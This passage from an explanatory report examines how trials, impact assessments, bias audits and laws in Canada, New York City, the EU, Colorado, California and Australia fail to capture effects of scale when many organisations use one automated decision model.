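Some feedback loops are too slow for any practical trial. The Wisconsin model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on pupils who had been in that grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, because the training data had to include whether they graduated. A warning given in 2015 could not affect the model's predictions until five years later, so a ten-year trial would cover only two rounds of this loop.

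A longer trial doesn't help an institution detect a distortion that builds up in its records if both groups' cases go into the same records, as in the Los Angeles policing trial. The institution would have to train a separate model on each group's records, which leaves each model with less data.

Rare shocks usually fall outside a trial. If a shock comes once every ten years on average, an 18-month trial has about a 14% chance of including one. The French trial overlapped with the start of the 2008 recession. Crépon and colleagues found clear losses among neighbours only in high-unemployment areas, and only for people who entered the trial as the recession began. If the trial had ended a year earlier, it might have shown no displacement.

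A trial run by one organisation misses effects that arise across organisations, because it can vary only that organisation's decisions. To detect the loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe in hiring, a trial would have to vary how many firms in a market share a model, as the French researchers varied the share of job seekers who got help. A vendor with many clients could do this by supplying different models to its clients in some markets, but an individual employer could not.

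## Do impact assessments, audits and laws look for effects of scale?

Institutions can usually choose whether to run a back-test or a trial, but some governments require them to answer set questions, in what is called an impact assessment, before they use an automated decision system. The assessor goes through a list of possible harms, estimates how serious each would be and records what the institution will do about it.

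The person responsible for an impact assessment usually works for the institution that wants the system. The Dutch government's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment* (2022), a form for public bodies, gives primary responsibility to the client who commissions the system. The form guides a four-part discussion. A lawyer, the project leader and an employee who knows the field attend all four parts, which gives that employee a chance to mention facts the model leaves out. A citizen panel attends only one part. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a study of impact assessments in fields from the environment to privacy, warns that self-assessment and narrow technical measures may neither capture the harms people experience nor help people contest them.

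### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete and publish an assessment before they use a system for administrative decisions. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, answers to 65 questions about risk add up to at most 169 points, and the percentage of points scored places the system at one of four levels. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points for these has its risk score reduced by 15%. For example, a system with 90 risk points is at Level III (53%), but the reduction would move it to Level II (45%). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more peer review and human involvement.

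The full list of questions is in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Several come close to effects of scale:

| Subject | What the form asks | What it doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | What share of clients the system will cover | How many people that is, and how fast it will decide their cases |
| Reversibility | Whether the effects can be reversed and how long they could last | How long corrections would take if thousands of people needed them at once |
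| Feedback | Whether the algorithm keeps learning, and whether staff will retrain and monitor it | Whether its decisions will change the records used for retraining |
| Shared vendors | Who built the system and whether it is a standard commercial product | Who else uses it |

A share is a poor measure of volume. A system that covers all 2,000 clients of a small programme falls in the top band, while one that covers 2 million of 10 million clients falls in the lowest. HMRC's equality assessment also relied on a share, putting the effect at under 1% of eligible recipients. The Canadian guide does suggest reviewing an assessment more often when a system handles many cases.

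The guide also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that doesn't know how long a harm could last gets the same score as one that knows it will be brief. This is a serious flaw when assessing effects of scale, which are often unknown before release.

The number of cases a system handles can have little effect on its impact score. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the questionnaire, covers a model used in recalculating unemployment benefits. New information about claimants leads to about 300,000 recalculations a year, and led to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the cases with no predicted change. The system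 scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, where peer review isn't required. The number of cases appears only in the project description, which earns no points.

The department rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as little or none, and reported that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. If that means one closed case in ten is wrong, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. Closing them also creates selective labels, because nobody finds out what the recalculation would have shown. The department planned to have staff check a random sample of these cases, which would supply the missing outcomes. It mentioned this plan in the description, although none of the questions covered it.

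### The case against predicting what individuals will do

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, want a more demanding kind of scrutiny. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples and examined eight of the most consequential, including tools for bail, child protection, hiring and lending. They raise seven objections:

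- An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Setting higher bail because someone seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.
- The recorded target may differ from what the institution cares about, as when cost stands in for illness.
- The training data may not match the place of use. The Public Safety Assessment drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions, but in some courts that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. Its thresholds then lead to too many detentions.
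- Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning.
- A system that meets a statistical definition of fairness can still deepen inequality between groups.
- A proper appeals process uses up much of the staff time that automation was meant to save. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and they had no effective way to object.
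- People respond to the rule. One proposed score would have given kidney transplants to the patients likely to live longest afterwards. Because younger patients would score higher, people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to look after them.

All seven objections applied to all eight systems, though the evidence was partial in some cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify how it avoids these flaws, and they offer 27 questions for this purpose. Normal Tech's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a summary by two of the researchers, recommends the questions to campaigners who want to challenge a system and to developers who want to check their own.

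The researchers say design changes can't easily fix these flaws, but two of their own examples suggest otherwise. A better target removed most of the bias in the health-cost product. They cite the first Epic sepsis model as evidence of the limits of prediction, but the second version was more accurate. However, outsiders had to expose both problems after hospitals had started using the products, which is a good reason to ask developers for evidence earlier.

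None of the seven objections is about many organisations using one model, although HireVue's widely used hiring software is among the eight systems.

Human decision-makers should have to answer the same questions. A court that rejects a risk score still has to decide whom to release, and the judge must also make a prediction to do so. The bail a judge sets can also make reoffending more likely, and the judge may also be guessing at something nobody can predict well. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the software. If every prediction about a person were illegitimate until justified, the judge's would be too, and most courts keep no record of a judge's errors that could be used to justify it.

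It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer of a new system, because the system may be hard to remove once every office depends on it. But the developer should have to show that the system is better than the process it replaces, not that it is free of all seven flaws. Canada's form partly covers this comparison, with questions about whether the department considered non-automated alternatives and whether anyone has reported harms in the existing service. The comparison should also include options that don't require predictions about individuals, such as giving extra help to the schools with the most dropouts.

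### Audits that pool employers

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use hiring software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires separate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

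Under *Data Requirements* in the Rules of the City of New York, several employers can rely on the same audit. An employer can use an audit based on other employers' records if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. A new customer can therefore start using the tool based on audit results for other companies' jobs and applicants.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a failure in a single job, as it did in the pymetrics records. Grouping only similar jobs does not solve this. Bommasani and colleagues report a pooled ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants to computer and mathematical jobs, just above the four-fifths threshold, but 17% of those positions failed the test individually.

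But small employers have good reason to pool their records. Suppose a tool recommends 24 of an employer's 40 white applicants and 18 of its 40 Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, but the gap could easily be due to chance. An auditor with records from 20 such employers could tell whether it was. The best solution is to publish the pooled result alongside a separate one for each employer or job with enough applicants. If the records identified applicants consistently, they could also show how many people were rejected by every employer, a count the city does not require.

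Evidence on compliance is poor. The State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the city struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, so they can't complain about it. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

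### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering effects of scale. It classifies many systems for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires their developers to manage risks, check training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It is less clear whether this covers a model that a developer retrains once a year and releases as a new version. Article 72 requires developers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

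Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must complete before first use. They must describe how long and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what could go wrong and what they would do about it. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do this, and nobody has to add up the effects of one product across all the organizations that use it. The Act does regulate "systemic risk" that can spread at scale, as McKenna and Hartzog note, but that term applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a credit score used by every bank.

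None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as employment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products is now August 2028. The amendment also revises the requirements for monitoring after release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

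Colorado cut back its requirements before they took effect. Its 2024 law would have made companies take reasonable care and assess the impact of high-risk systems every year, but the state replaced it in May 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both duties but keeps requirements for disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong information and sometimes get a human review, but EPIC, a privacy organisation, points out that they can't sue. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

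Rules that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 set the same date for businesses that use automated technology for important decisions, such as those about loans or jobs. These businesses must tell people beforehand, explain decisions on request and in many cases let people opt out. They must also assess privacy risks and review that assessment at least every three years. The rules on automated decisions cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business could therefore argue, as HMRC did about its child benefit checks, that its staff make the decisions.

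Australia still has no general law on automated decisions in government. The royal commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework, publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could compare systems across agencies and over time. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to carry out the recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own framework, according to a report reproduced in Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a disability insurance bill that would allow more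 automated decisions with few safeguards.

| Where | Position in December 2026 | Must anyone examine effects across organisations? | Must anyone examine effects over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | In force for federal departments | No | Yes, each department for its own system |
| New York City | In force, poorly enforced | No, though an audit may pool employers | A new audit each year |
| European Union | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Only interaction with other AI systems, where relevant | Yes, the developer |
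| Colorado | Starts in January 2027 | No | No |
| California | Duties on automated decisions start in January 2027 | No | A review at least every three years |
| Australia | No general law | No | No |

### Harms that no single claimant can prove

McKenna and Hartzog argue that remedies for individual injuries can't address harms that exist only in the aggregate. For example, if the five lenders that share one model all wrongly refuse an applicant, she could sue one of them, but that lender could answer that its error rate is no higher than it would be with its own model. The other four also refuse her because they use the same model, and no single lender decided that all five would use it. Colorado's right to correct information wouldn't help her either if her file is accurate and the model underrates people like her.

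A class action, in which many people sue together, adds up its members' injuries. In McKenna and Hartzog's terms, it addresses "more" harm but not "different" harm. The court also does not have to consider people outside the case, such as those a model judges using patterns learned from the members' data.

A lawsuit over one person's case can still work well when every decision has the same fault. In *Amato v Commonwealth*, in November 2019, an Australian court declared, with the government's consent, that one woman's debt was invalid because it was based only on averaged income. The same reasoning applied to everyone whose debt was calculated that way.

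For harms that don't work this way, McKenna and Hartzog suggest court orders that change a practice for everyone, and agencies that can make rules without first proving harm to an individual. They also favour precaution, because by the time an effect of scale is visible, people may depend too heavily on the technology to give it up. Regular reviews would let lawmakers relax rules that turn out to be unnecessary.

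Laws could impose some duties only above a certain size, as in a US Senate bill aimed at platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users. For decision systems, the threshold would have to count everyone a model screens, across all the organisations that use it. If 200 employers each screen 5,000 people with the same product, each employer's use looks small, but the product screens a million applications in total.

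Broader duties have drawbacks. Technology companies warned that Colorado's original law would drive businesses out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. That law never took effect, so its actual effect on businesses is unknown. Precaution can also delay a system that would help people. If the New York bail simulation was right, then every month the city went without the model, it kept people in jail who could have been released with no increase in crime.

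An employer can't examine its competitors' decisions, so a duty to look for systemic rejection would have to fall on the vendor or a regulator. The vendor Pymetrics could check for it because it gave each applicant one identifier across all its clients. A regulator that wanted to check several vendors would have to link people's applications across the whole market, and the resulting database would put their privacy at risk.
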